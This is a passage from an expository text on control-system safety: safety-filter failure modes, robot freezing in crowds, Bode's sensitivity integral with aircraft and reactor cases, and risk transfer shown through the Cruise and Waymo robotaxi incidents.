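The speed limit in the table assumes that the agent can change speed instantly. With κ = 2, the rule would let a car travel at 20 m/s when it is 10 metres from the wall, but a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from that speed.

A better barrier function for the car is the distance left over after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/(2a). The condition then limits the car's acceleration to

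a·(κh/v − 1).

At h = 0 this requires exactly full braking, which the car can deliver. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, the car has 20 metres to spare. With κ = 0.5 it must already brake at 2.5 m/s², and with κ = 2 it may still accelerate at up to 5 m/s². The choice of κ still trades speed against margin, but every value now keeps the car inside the safe set.

That holds only if the model is right. If worn brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, a car that starts braking 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s hits it at almost 9 m/s.

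The designer also has to allow for disturbances in advance. Suppose gusts can push the agent towards the edge at up to 1 m/s. With κ = 0.5, the speed limit falls from 5 to 4 m/s at 10 metres and from 1 m/s to zero at 2 metres. If the agent is closer than that, it has to move away. A persistent gust of 1.5 m/s can still push the agent over the edge under this rule. Normally distributed gusts have no maximum speed, so no fixed allowance can cover all of them.

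The guarantee also assumes that the filter acts continuously. An agent with κ = 2 that holds each speed for half a second covers all of its remaining distance in one step.

### Stuck behind an obstacle

Even when all the assumptions hold, the filter can keep the controller from finishing the task. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar and the nominal controller steers straight for it. At the pillar, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the surface. The entire velocity points that way, so the robot stops. Moving sideways would let it get around the pillar, but the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the robot safe, and stopping is a smaller change than moving sideways.

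If the controller pulls the robot towards the goal equally strongly in every direction, a small nudge is enough to free it. Once the robot is slightly off the line, part of the proposed velocity points along the pillar's surface, so the robot slides round it. Only robots that arrive exactly on the line stay at the resting point, so almost none get trapped.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that such a point can also attract the robots around it. Their program always enforces the safety constraint but can relax the constraint on progress towards the goal, with a penalty. In their simulation, the obstacle has a radius of 1.5 and its centre is 3 units from the goal. The controller's pull is six times as strong across the line from the goal to the obstacle as along it, which draws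 a robot slightly off the line back onto it before it can go round the obstacle. For these distances, a ratio above three is enough. Robots that started near the far side of the obstacle stopped there, and even one that started about 2.6 units from the obstacle's surface never reached the goal.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that changing κ, or choosing a different valid barrier function for the same region, neither moves nor removes these resting points. They also found that, for a system with two state variables and a single bounded obstacle, if every resting point is either a saddle or attracts nearby trajectories, there is one more saddle than there are attracting points. A saddle holds only trajectories that approach from exactly the right direction. The filter therefore always creates at least one resting point in such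 a system, and the best case is a single saddle.

A robot at such a point satisfies every safety condition but never reaches its goal, like the livelocked drones in Stroeve's simulations. The cost of the task then grows without limit, even though the filter was meant to add safety at the lowest cost.

### Runaway states and endless loops

A filter can also keep one quantity safe while another grows without limit. The simplest example from Choi and colleagues has three state variables and one control u:

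dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃.

The safety rule is that x₁ must not become negative. Since u affects x₁ only through x₂, the filter applies the barrier condition twice, with rates 2 and 3, and requires u ≥ −6x₁ − 5x₂.

When a = −1, x₃ shrinks if nothing drives it. The filter corrects the controller slightly, and the system still reaches its target. When a = 1, x₃ grows on its own. The nominal controller alone could still bring the system to its target and keep x₁ nonnegative. But the filter intervenes because x₁ is falling faster than the barrier condition allows, and x₃ then grows without limit.

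The system could not recover because the difference x₃ − x₁ changes at a rate of (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. Once the difference is positive, it continues to grow under every controller that keeps x₁ nonnegative. A reachability analysis that counted a runaway x₃ as a failure would have marked states with a positive difference as unsafe, but the barrier function covers only x₁.

Choi and colleagues propose a *minimum-phase condition* to rule this out. The condition concerns the part of the state that the barrier function leaves out, here x₃. It holds if some controller can make that part settle while pushing only in the direction the barrier condition permits. For linear systems with one control, this is possible only if that part settles without any push, as it does when a = −1.

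The second example from Choi and colleagues is a pole balanced on a cart, where the pole must stay within 60 degrees of upright. A plain filter kept the pole within this limit, but the cart drifted away. They then added a control law meant to bring the cart back. The cart still drifted with a barrier rate κ of 2, but everything stayed bounded with a rate of 10. The usual advice that a smaller κ is more cautious therefore fails here, because the smaller value protects the pole but lets the cart drift.

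Mestres and Chen's group proved that, for every linear system with fewer independent controls than state variables, there is some safe region that forces the state to diverge from certain starting points, whichever controller enforces it. The safety requirement itself causes the divergence in those cases, so neither retuning the filter nor replacing it would help.

Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, give a test for unbounded trajectories in linear systems with one flat safety boundary. Such a system follows one linear rule while the filter is inactive and another while it is active. If the rule for the active filter has a positive real eigenvalue, meaning a motion that grows exponentially without oscillating, some trajectories grow without bound along the boundary. In their two-variable example the eigenvalue is about 0.87, so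 this motion doubles roughly every 0.8 units of time. When there is only one control, changing κ or the gains of the nominal controller does not affect the test's result.

The test is inconclusive for some systems. In two of their three-variable examples, the active rule produces growing oscillations, yet one system returns to its target from every starting point while the other diverges. The filter switches off during part of each oscillation, so the outcome depends on how the two rules combine.

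A filtered system can also circle forever. In a three-dimensional example from Mestres and colleagues (2025), the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 2 units from the goal. Without the filter, the system spirals towards the line through the goal and the ball's centre faster than it moves along that line to the goal. On the side of the ball facing away from the goal, this motion pushes the system against the surface. The filter cancels the motion into the ball but not the rotation, so the system circles on the surface without getting nearer to the goal.

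This circle exists for every κ, but it is less dangerous in practice than an attracting resting point. The example's equations imply that a small push along the surface dislodges the system from the circle. Depending on its direction, the push sends the system round the ball to the goal or to a resting point on the far side, where it stays. In two dimensions, a large enough κ rules out such loops.

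### Repairs and their price

Raising κ is the simplest repair. It makes the filter act later and disturb the nominal controller less. If the safety boundary is bounded, like the surface of a pillar, a large enough κ also keeps the system from diverging. But the agent then approaches the boundary faster and needs stronger brakes, and raising κ doesn't remove the resting points.

Reis and colleagues remove resting points on the boundary by letting their program rotate the controller's pull as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull never points straight into the surface. In simulation, every robot then reached the goal, including those that had been stuck. The method requires a convex barrier function and a robot that can push in every direction. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, point out that it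 also assumes, without proof, that the enlarged program always has a solution. This gap is serious because a program without a solution gives the robot no safe action.

Tan and Dimarogonas propose a change to the original program that needs no further assumptions. It removes all unwanted resting points inside the safe region but only one type on the boundary. Its guarantee that the system reaches the goal holds only for starting points near the goal.

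Stopping a runaway state usually requires another actuator or a different nominal controller. In their three-variable example, Choi and colleagues made x₃ settle by adding a second control that acts directly on it. For the cart and pole, they added a motor that twists the pole and a condition that keeps the cart roughly in place. The pole reached its target of 55 degrees without passing 60, and the cart stopped drifting. Their analysis assumes that the controls can apply as much force as necessary, and they acknowledge that real limits on force may make it impossible to stabilise the rest of the state.

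In the 2026 work, Mestres and colleagues instead choose the nominal controller with the filter in mind. They look for one energy-like quantity that shrinks whether or not the filter is active. If such a quantity exists, the system returns to its target from every starting point in the safe region. A computer can search for a suitable controller by solving a pair of matrix inequalities. In their test on a model of a mid-size aircraft at 25,000 feet, with the roll rate capped at 0.4 radians per second, a controller from a standard design method already met the condition. The result covers only linear systems with one flat boundary, so it would not apply to the robot and its pillar.

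Except for raising κ, these repairs give up some of the modularity that made filters attractive, because the designer can no longer attach a safety layer to an arbitrary controller and expect it to complete the task. This matters most when the nominal controller is a learned program whose behaviour nobody can write as an equation. The filter can still keep the system inside the safe region, but none of these results shows that the system will reach its goal.

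### The freezing robot problem

Even without a safety filter, a robot in a crowd can stop because its predictions leave no clear path. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed this *freezing robot problem* in 2010. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that judges every forward path unsafe, so the robot stands still or swings between two directions.

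One cause is that uncertainty grows with time. A pedestrian who walks at 1.3 m/s can be anywhere within 2.6 metres of the starting point after two seconds. A planner that must be safe against every possible movement has to treat that whole circle as occupied, so one person in the middle of a five-metre-wide corridor blocks it. With several people, the circles overlap and cover most of a room.

Researchers tried to improve prediction by replanning often and by building more accurate models of how individuals walk, but Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction would not be enough. Suppose the robot knows everyone's path exactly. If it needs a one-metre gap and the widest gap between the people coming towards it is 80 centimetres, no path is open. In a real crowd, people would shift a little as the robot approached, and the gap would widen. A planner that treats their paths as fixed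 misses this opening however accurate its forecasts are, so it stops or makes a long detour, which Fan and colleagues say can itself be dangerous.

The argument is convincing for dense crowds, where people get through only because others make room. It matters less in a half-empty hall, where smaller circles of uncertainty may be enough to open a path. Planning for cooperation also weakens the safety guarantee, because it replaces a bound on what people might do with an estimate of what they will probably do. A robot that moves forward expecting someone to step aside will hit a person who is looking at a phone, unless it can stop in time.

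Fan and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to steer a robot through crowds. The program takes in laser measurements, the robot's velocity and the direction of the goal, and outputs a new velocity. It has no explicit model of cooperation but can learn to allow for it. They combined it with a method for recovering the robot's position when people block its view of landmarks, because the robot also needs its position to plan a route. However, a learned policy comes without a proof that it will avoid collisions.

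Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) try to keep a robot out of situations where it would freeze in *Frozone*. A depth camera tracks the people ahead. The program picks out those walking roughly across the robot's path towards it, predicts where they will soon be and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions. It then turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids this zone, passing behind people where possible.

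Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report that the robot froze more than 80% less often than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios. Their method does not assume that pedestrians cooperate, and it is intended for crowds of up to one person per square metre. They acknowledge that in denser crowds it is difficult to avoid freezing completely without cooperation. The robot also takes a longer route, and if it is already surrounded, it has no zone left to steer around.

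A robot may stay still even when safe paths remain. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) uses small simulated grids to classify ways a robot's planning can go wrong. In one, called *paralysis*, the robot keeps planning but does not move. Overly conservative collision margins can cause this by ruling out both possible first moves. A near-tie between two good routes can also cause it if starting either route has a small cost and the robot replans at every step.

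Suppose starting to move has a cost of 2 and waiting one step has a cost of 1. A planner that compares only these two costs will wait, and at the next step it faces the same choice. After a hundred steps it has accumulated a cost of 100 to avoid a cost of 2. Howard's remedies include committing to a plan for a short time and switching only when another plan is better by a clear margin. These rules can end a tie, but they don't help when the collision margins rule out every move. Someone then has to reduce the margins or leave the robot stopped, and a stopped vehicle on a public road can itself be a hazard.

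## Feedback trade-offs that no controller escapes

In a linear feedback loop with realistic hardware, a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published this limit in 1945 in a book on feedback amplifiers. No redesign can remove it, though a better filter or planner can often free a stuck robot.

### How a correction can make things worse

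Suppose the gusts on the mountain road alternately push the vehicle one metre to the right and one metre to the left. Without steering, each gust undoes the one before, so the vehicle swings half a metre either side of its average position. A controller that cancels the whole deviation at every step doubles these swings. Its correction for a gust to the right takes effect together with the next gust to the left, so the vehicle ends up a metre to the left. If the gusts all push the same way, though, the same controller holds the vehicle one metre off its intended line, while an unsteered vehicle would drift over the edge.

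The *sensitivity function* S gives this factor for every frequency. It is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback, divided by its size without. If L is the factor by which a signal changes on one trip round the loop, through the controller and the system, then a disturbance d produces an effect y = d − L·y, so

S = 1/(1 + L).

L describes both the size and the delay of the returning signal. A slow disturbance returns almost in step, so a large L makes S small. If the signal returns half a cycle late, L is negative. At L = −0.5 the disturbance doubles, and at L = −1 the loop is on the verge of instability. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) explains that S is the reciprocal of the distance between L and −1, so the largest value of S shows how close the loop is to instability.

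### Bode's integral

Bode's result concerns the logarithm of S, which is negative where feedback helps and positive where it harms. For a system that is stable without control,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

where ω is the frequency. For an unstable system, the right-hand side is π times the sum of the unstable poles. A *pole* p is the rate of one of the system's natural motions, which grows or shrinks like e^(pt), so it is unstable when p is positive. (For oscillating motions, only the real part of p counts.)

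The formula holds for any linear controller with fixed settings that stabilises the loop, provided L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) outlines the usual proof, which uses Cauchy's theorem on complex functions. Emami-Naeini and de Roover relate the integral to how far feedback moves the poles, which gives a shorter explanation.

At each frequency, every pole p of the uncontrolled system multiplies |S| by √(ω² + p²), and every pole of the controlled system divides it by the same expression. A standard integral turns this into

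∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = (π/2) × (sum of the poles' sizes before control − sum of their sizes after).

When L falls as fast as 1/ω², feedback can move the poles but can't change their sum. If it moves poles at −1 and −3 to −2 and −2, their sizes add up to 4 before and after, so the integral is zero. If the poles start at +1 and −5, their sum is still −4, so feedback can also move both to −2. Their sizes then add up to 6 before and 4 after, so the integral is π, which matches the formula for an unstable pole at 1.

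For a system with a single pole at −1 and a controller that responds in proportion to the error, L falls only as 1/ω, and feedback reduces disturbances at every frequency. But real sensors, computers and actuators add further lags, so L eventually falls faster than 1/ω in any physical loop.

### What a tenfold reduction costs

Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances tenfold between 0 and 1 rad/s (1 rad/s is about one cycle every six seconds). This contributes −ln 10, or −2.3, to the integral. If the hardware works reliably up to 5 rad/s and |S| is close to 1 beyond that, the range from 1 to 5 rad/s has to contribute +2.3. The average of ln|S| over that range is then 0.58, which corresponds to amplifying disturbances by a factor of about 1.8.

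| Usable bandwidth | Unstable pole | Average amplification above 1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rad/s | none | 1.8 |
| 3 rad/s | none | 3.2 |
| 5 rad/s | 1 rad/s | 3.9 |
| 10 rad/s | 1 rad/s | 1.8 |

These are geometric averages, so the peak is at least as high. A peak of 3.9 guarantees a gain margin of only 1.34.

Physical systems limit how thinly a designer can spread the amplification across frequencies, as Gunter Stein explained in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003). In principle, spreading it over an infinite range would make it unnoticeable. But a thin layer requires L to follow a precise curve over a wide range of frequencies, and physical systems stop behaving predictably above some frequency. Stein compared the conserved quantity to dirt, which a ditch digger can move but never get rid of.

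|S| is only approximately 1 beyond the bandwidth, and Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, prove a bound on the error from treating it as 1. If L is at most 0.1 at 5 rad/s and then falls with the inverse square of frequency, higher frequencies can account for at most 0.75 of the 2.3, so the average amplification between 1 and 5 rad/s is still at least 1.47.

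More bandwidth doesn't always help. Some systems first respond in the wrong direction. An aircraft, for example, sinks slightly before it climbs because its tail has to push down to raise the nose. A second integral applies to these systems, and it gives less weight to high frequencies. If the wrong-way response corresponds to a rate of 1 rad/s, half of the weight lies below that frequency. Reducing disturbances tenfold below 1 rad/s then forces an average tenfold amplification above it, and faster hardware doesn't change this.

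### Satellites that pointed better with less control

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which disturbances are present. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared controllers for a satellite's reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the satellite, in *What's New is What's Old*. The peak of |S| was 1.34 at half the reference bandwidth, 1.92 at the reference bandwidth and 3.29 at one and a half times it. In a simulation with slow, medium and fast disturbances, the controller with the lowest bandwidth let the least disturbance through.

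The team that tuned SORCE, a NASA satellite launched in 2003 to study the Sun, first raised the bandwidth as far as the usual stability margins allowed. The satellite only narrowly met its pointing requirement, because noise from its star trackers fell in the frequency range that feedback amplified. Halving the bandwidth gave much better pointing in a detailed flight simulation and roughly doubled the gain margin. SORCE had flown with the lower bandwidth for seven years when Ruth and colleagues wrote about it.

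A controller that acts more forcefully can therefore incur a higher action cost and be less safe. The SORCE case also shows that the designer can reduce the harm even though the integral is fixed, by moving the amplification to frequencies where disturbances are small.

### The X-29 and Chernobyl

An unstable system allows fewer such choices. The designers of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, made it slightly unstable at supersonic speed to improve its aerodynamics. This design made it violently unstable at lower speeds. Its unstable pole reached 6 rad/s, so a small pitch error doubled in about an eighth of a second. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

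He put the usable bandwidth at 40 rad/s. Above that the fuselage began to bend unpredictably, and the flight computers, which updated their commands 80 times a second, could no longer pass signals accurately. The designers wanted good performance up to 3 rad/s. If |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to that point and then stays flat until 40, Bode's integral gives the height of the flat part:

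ln|S| = (6π + 3)/40.

This makes |S| about 1.7, close to the 1.75 that Stein reads from his curves. The instability accounts for 18.8 of the 21.8 in the numerator, so giving up performance would have lowered |S| only a little.

The best phase margin Stein obtained from this shape was 35 degrees, while the military standard required 45. Several teams had used advanced software to search for a better controller and discovered the limit only late in the project. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the standard for it, and it completed 374 test flights without incident despite the risk from its thin margin.

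Stein suggests that the usable bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. Even at that ratio, with a pole of 4 rad/s and the same 40 rad/s of bandwidth, the calculated |S| is about 1.5, which guarantees a phase margin of only 40 degrees.

Limited force adds a danger that Bode's integral does not account for. If a deviation x grows at a rate p·x and the controller can push back with at most U, recovery is impossible once x exceeds U/p. The safe set is bounded, and doubling p halves it. Limits on how fast a control surface can move have a similar effect. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces reached those speed limits. Engineers redesigned the controller, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded.

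Stein's last case is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Operating rules therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. During preparations for a test, an operator forgot to engage the automatic power hold, and power dropped to 30 megawatts. The operators brought it back to 200 by withdrawing control rods. Heavy feedwater flow then left no steam in the reactor, which weakened the reaction, so the operators withdrew still more rods to hold the power at 200. Only six to eight remained, though the rules required at least 30. The operators also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the test began and steam built up, the controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but there were too few of them and they moved too slowly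 to prevent the explosion.

From the final rise in power, Stein estimates the unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 rad/s, much slower than the X-29's. He criticizes the designers for relying on written rules to keep the reactor out of its unstable region when reliable hardware could have enforced them. He argues that there would have been time to save the plant if the shutdown circuits had stayed on. He took the facts from a seminar held in the year of the accident and calls his interpretation very simplified. Chernobyl illustrates the limits of control force and of human rules better than it illustrates Bode's integral, which plays no part in the argument.

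### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

For linear systems with quadratic costs and exact measurements, minimising expected cost produces a controller with a sensible stability margin. In continuous time, this controller keeps the system stable at any actuator strength above half the assumed value, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

With noisy measurements, the best controller first estimates the state with a *Kalman filter*, which combines a model's prediction with each new measurement, and then acts on the estimate. Engineers call this linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

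He proved this with an example that has two state variables and one measurement. Let q be the price of deviation relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the disturbance relative to measurement noise. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than assumed by more than a fraction

1 / [ (2 + √(4 + q)) · (2 + √(4 + σ)) ].

With q and σ both equal to 1, a 5.6% error in the actuator's strength is enough to destabilize the system. With both equal to 100, 0.7% is enough, and raising them further can make the margin arbitrarily small. The controller is still optimal for the model. The expected cost includes random disturbances but assumes that the actuator's strength is known exactly, so a margin against errors in that strength does not lower the cost. Doyle's example is unstable without control. He says that stable examples are easy to construct, but the paper gives none.

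Designers therefore check the margins of each design, as Doyle advised. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, but in his example the effect depends on where the noise enters. Increasing σ makes the margin worse, while assuming a huge disturbance that enters only through the actuator restores the phase margin to about 61 degrees. The filter then gives more weight to its measurements, so more sensor noise reaches the actuator. H-infinity control, which is designed for the worst disturbance, can limit the peak of |S| directly.

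None of these methods changes Bode's integral. Ruth and colleagues conclude that the only real improvement for a very unstable aircraft or missile may be to change the machine itself, with faster actuators, more frequent measurements or a better-placed centre of gravity.

### Robust yet fragile

Doyle later argued that complex systems in general face this kind of trade-off. Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, describe systems that design or evolution has tuned to cope with common disturbances, and call the result *highly optimized tolerance*. Such systems are "robust yet fragile", meaning that they handle the disturbances they are built for but are vulnerable to rare events and design flaws. Carlson and Doyle argue that this behaviour is "inevitably intertwined" with a highly structured internal design. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and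 Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, add that much of a system's complexity exists to make it robust but can also make it fragile. In a profile by Discover (2007), Doyle gave his own body as an example, because training for triathlons had exposed it to problems that other people rarely have.

The thesis fits the X-29 and the LQG controller well, but Bode's theorem doesn't prove it for a company or a forest. The theorem applies only to a linear loop with fixed properties, and the conserved quantity is the integral of ln|S| over frequency. Nobody has shown that an organisation has a corresponding quantity, let alone one that stays constant. People in an organisation can also notice a new weakness and change the rules, which a controller with fixed settings can't do.

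Even when fragility moves elsewhere, the trade can be worthwhile. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* describes how feedback in growing tissue makes cell numbers less sensitive to growth and death rates but more sensitive to the strength of the feedback, which helps if the feedback is more reliable than the rates. *Degeneracy* argues that new components only sometimes create new vulnerabilities, and that evolution can favour them when they prevent more harm than they cause.

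*An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* accepts that optimised systems are often sensitive to particular disturbances, but considers this a minor drawback because those disturbances are rare. That is reasonable when the system can recover from failures, but much less reassuring when a single rare disturbance can destroy it.

The biological evidence is mixed. *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* found that higher ethanol yield, biomass yield and cell dry weight were associated with lower robustness, but faster growth was associated with higher robustness. The growth result counts against a trade-off in every trait, but it doesn't rule one out at the limit of what yeast can do, because a strain far from that limit can improve in both growth and robustness. This also makes the general thesis hard to test, since a supporter can answer any counterexample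 by saying that the system was not yet fully optimised.

*Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* disputes the starting point, arguing that living things are robust because evolution has not made them very efficient. It cites work on ecosystems that found a trade-off between robustness and efficiency. Unlike Bode's trade-off, which exchanges one disturbance for another, this one would let an ecosystem become safer by giving up some output. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proves that performance conflicts with robustness to changes in a network's connections, but only for networks with linear dynamics.

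For organisations and ecosystems, "robust yet fragile" is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check case by case. Someone who claims that a safety measure has made a hospital or fishery fragile should be able to name the disturbance that the hospital or fishery now handles worse and explain how the measure caused this.

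## When avoiding one failure causes another

On a mountain road with a drop on each side, the edge problem has two possible failures. Moving away from one edge brings the vehicle closer to the other, so beyond some point it can lower one risk only by raising the other. This is a *risk transfer*, in which reducing the probability or severity of one failure increases that of another, whether for the agent, for someone else or at a later time.

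### A corridor with two edges

Suppose an agent is in a corridor between two edges, A and B, and a gust pushes it sideways by a normally distributed distance with mean zero. The corridor is six standard deviations wide, so an agent in the middle is three standard deviations from each edge. It falls over each edge with probability 0.00135, which makes its total chance of a fall 0.0027.

Now suppose the designer considers only A and sets a penalty of a million for a fall there, with c = 1 as before. The agent keeps 5.08 standard deviations from A, just as it did when there was only one edge, and its chance of falling there drops to about two in ten million. But this leaves it only 0.92 standard deviations from B, where its chance of falling is about 0.18. The total chance of a fall has risen 66-fold, although a safety record that covers only A would show the chance dropping by a factor of about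 7,000.

Whether the move was a mistake depends on what a fall at B costs. More caution pays only if the loss it avoids exceeds its action cost plus the losses it adds elsewhere:

(pₐ − pₐ′)·Kₐ > action cost + Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)·Kᵢ

Here pₐ and pₐ′ are the probabilities of the targeted failure before and after the change, and the sum runs over every other failure that the change affects. We call this the *net-risk test*. Moving from the middle to 5.08 avoids an expected loss of about 1,350 at A and has an action cost of 2.08. It also raises the chance of a fall at B by 0.177, so the move is worthwhile only if the loss from a fall at B is less than about 7,600.

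If a fall at B costs 10,000, a hundredth as much as one at A, the expected losses are as follows.

| Distance from A | Chance of a fall at A | Chance of a fall at B | Expected loss from falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 | 1,360 |
| 3.77 | 0.00008 | 0.013 | 210 |
| 5.08 | 0.0000002 | 0.18 | 1,780 |

The full move from 3.00 to 5.08 fails the test, but the first 0.77 of it passes easily. The rest saves 82 at A and adds more than 1,600 at B. A designer should therefore apply the test to each extra step of caution, because a verdict on the whole package can hide a good measure that someone has taken too far. (Nothing here is conserved, as Bode's integral is, so the corridor has a best position.)

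### Three premises behind "more cautious means safer"

We can infer that an agent makes the world safer by taking more care against one failure only if three conditions hold. The agent's objective must count every failure that its actions affect, other people must not change their behaviour in response, and the cautious action, which is usually to stop, must do no harm itself.

Often all three hold well enough. A car that slows down near a school lowers the risk to the children and to its own passengers, and the traffic behind has time to adjust. But the frozen robot in a crowd and the drones that kept turning away from each other endlessly satisfied their safety rules without finishing their tasks. Starlink's manoeuvres may also make its satellites harder for other operators to predict.

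### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

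The pullover was itself a safety measure. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose a response to each collision based on its location, its apparent severity and who else was involved. In many cases the car left the traffic lane rather than staying where it was. The software classified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to a minimum.

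Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The software wrongly identified the woman's position, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over could have done little to clear the road. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was moving. Another cautious rule limited the harm by bringing the car to a gradual stop when the trapped woman made a wheel slip. Without that rule, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

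The manoeuvre was safe only if the software identified the collision correctly, and it had to do so when its sensors were least reliable. The car's own body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors. This could be called a perception error, since the car would have stayed still if it had located her, but the decision to move was also risky. Waiting a few seconds for a person to look would have had very little downside, whereas driving off risked an irreversible injury.

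More caution *before* the impact would have helped. While the woman crossed its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It tracked her as she stopped in the next lane, but did not account for the danger the other car posed to her. Braking as soon as she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, would have prevented the collision. Caution was therefore not a single setting that Cruise could have turned up.

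Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in these circumstances. It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. But a stationary car can block an ambulance, and San Francisco had already complained that Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews. Because such collisions are so rare, the change reduces net risk only if it applies to few collisions or if the extra stops rarely hurt anyone.

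### Robotaxis in a power cut

Two years later, driverless cars caused harm by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo says it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was younger.

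A precaution that briefly delays one car can cause long delays when many cars take it at once. Suppose ten workers each answer one request a minute. At eight requests a minute, a car rarely waits long. At fifteen, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour a new request joins 300 others and waits half an hour. A designer who tuned the checks on single cars would have measured an action cost of a few seconds, but the delay depends on how many other cars send requests at the same moment, and a power cut makes them all send requests together. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is hard if the software and its remote staff treat each car as independent.

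SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator on behalf of the city's emergency services, contains the most detailed public account. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. The cars resolved 96% of these stalls by driving on, which leaves up to 64 that needed someone to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives at least 63 retrievals. (Its summary also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to confuse stalls with cars.)

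The city's records list three incidents in which Waymo cars obstructed the fire department. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car so more crews could get in. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold.

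These figures don't show how much harm the checks caused overall. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with Waymo. The city also thinks its counts are too low, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. The net-risk test also requires knowing how many collisions the checks prevent, which Waymo hasn't published. At a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has per car.

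Even so, the third premise clearly failed. A stopped car is safe for its passenger but endangers a patient in an ambulance behind it, and crash statistics don't include that harm. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports that Waymo's data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, while a CNN investigation found disruption to emergency services. These findings can both be true, and a complete comparison would combine the reduction in crashes with the harm from disruption.

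Waymo is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes the first failure more likely again, because fewer checks leave more of the decisions to the software. Adding remote workers would shorten the queue without leaving more decisions to the software, but it would cost more. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the US government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

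### Cutting the power to prevent a fire

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility whose substation burned, faces a similar trade-off whenever strong winds blow over dry land. In November 2018 one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. In October 2019 PG&E switched off lines ahead of several windstorms, and the largest shut-off left more than 900,000 customer accounts, or over two million people, without electricity.

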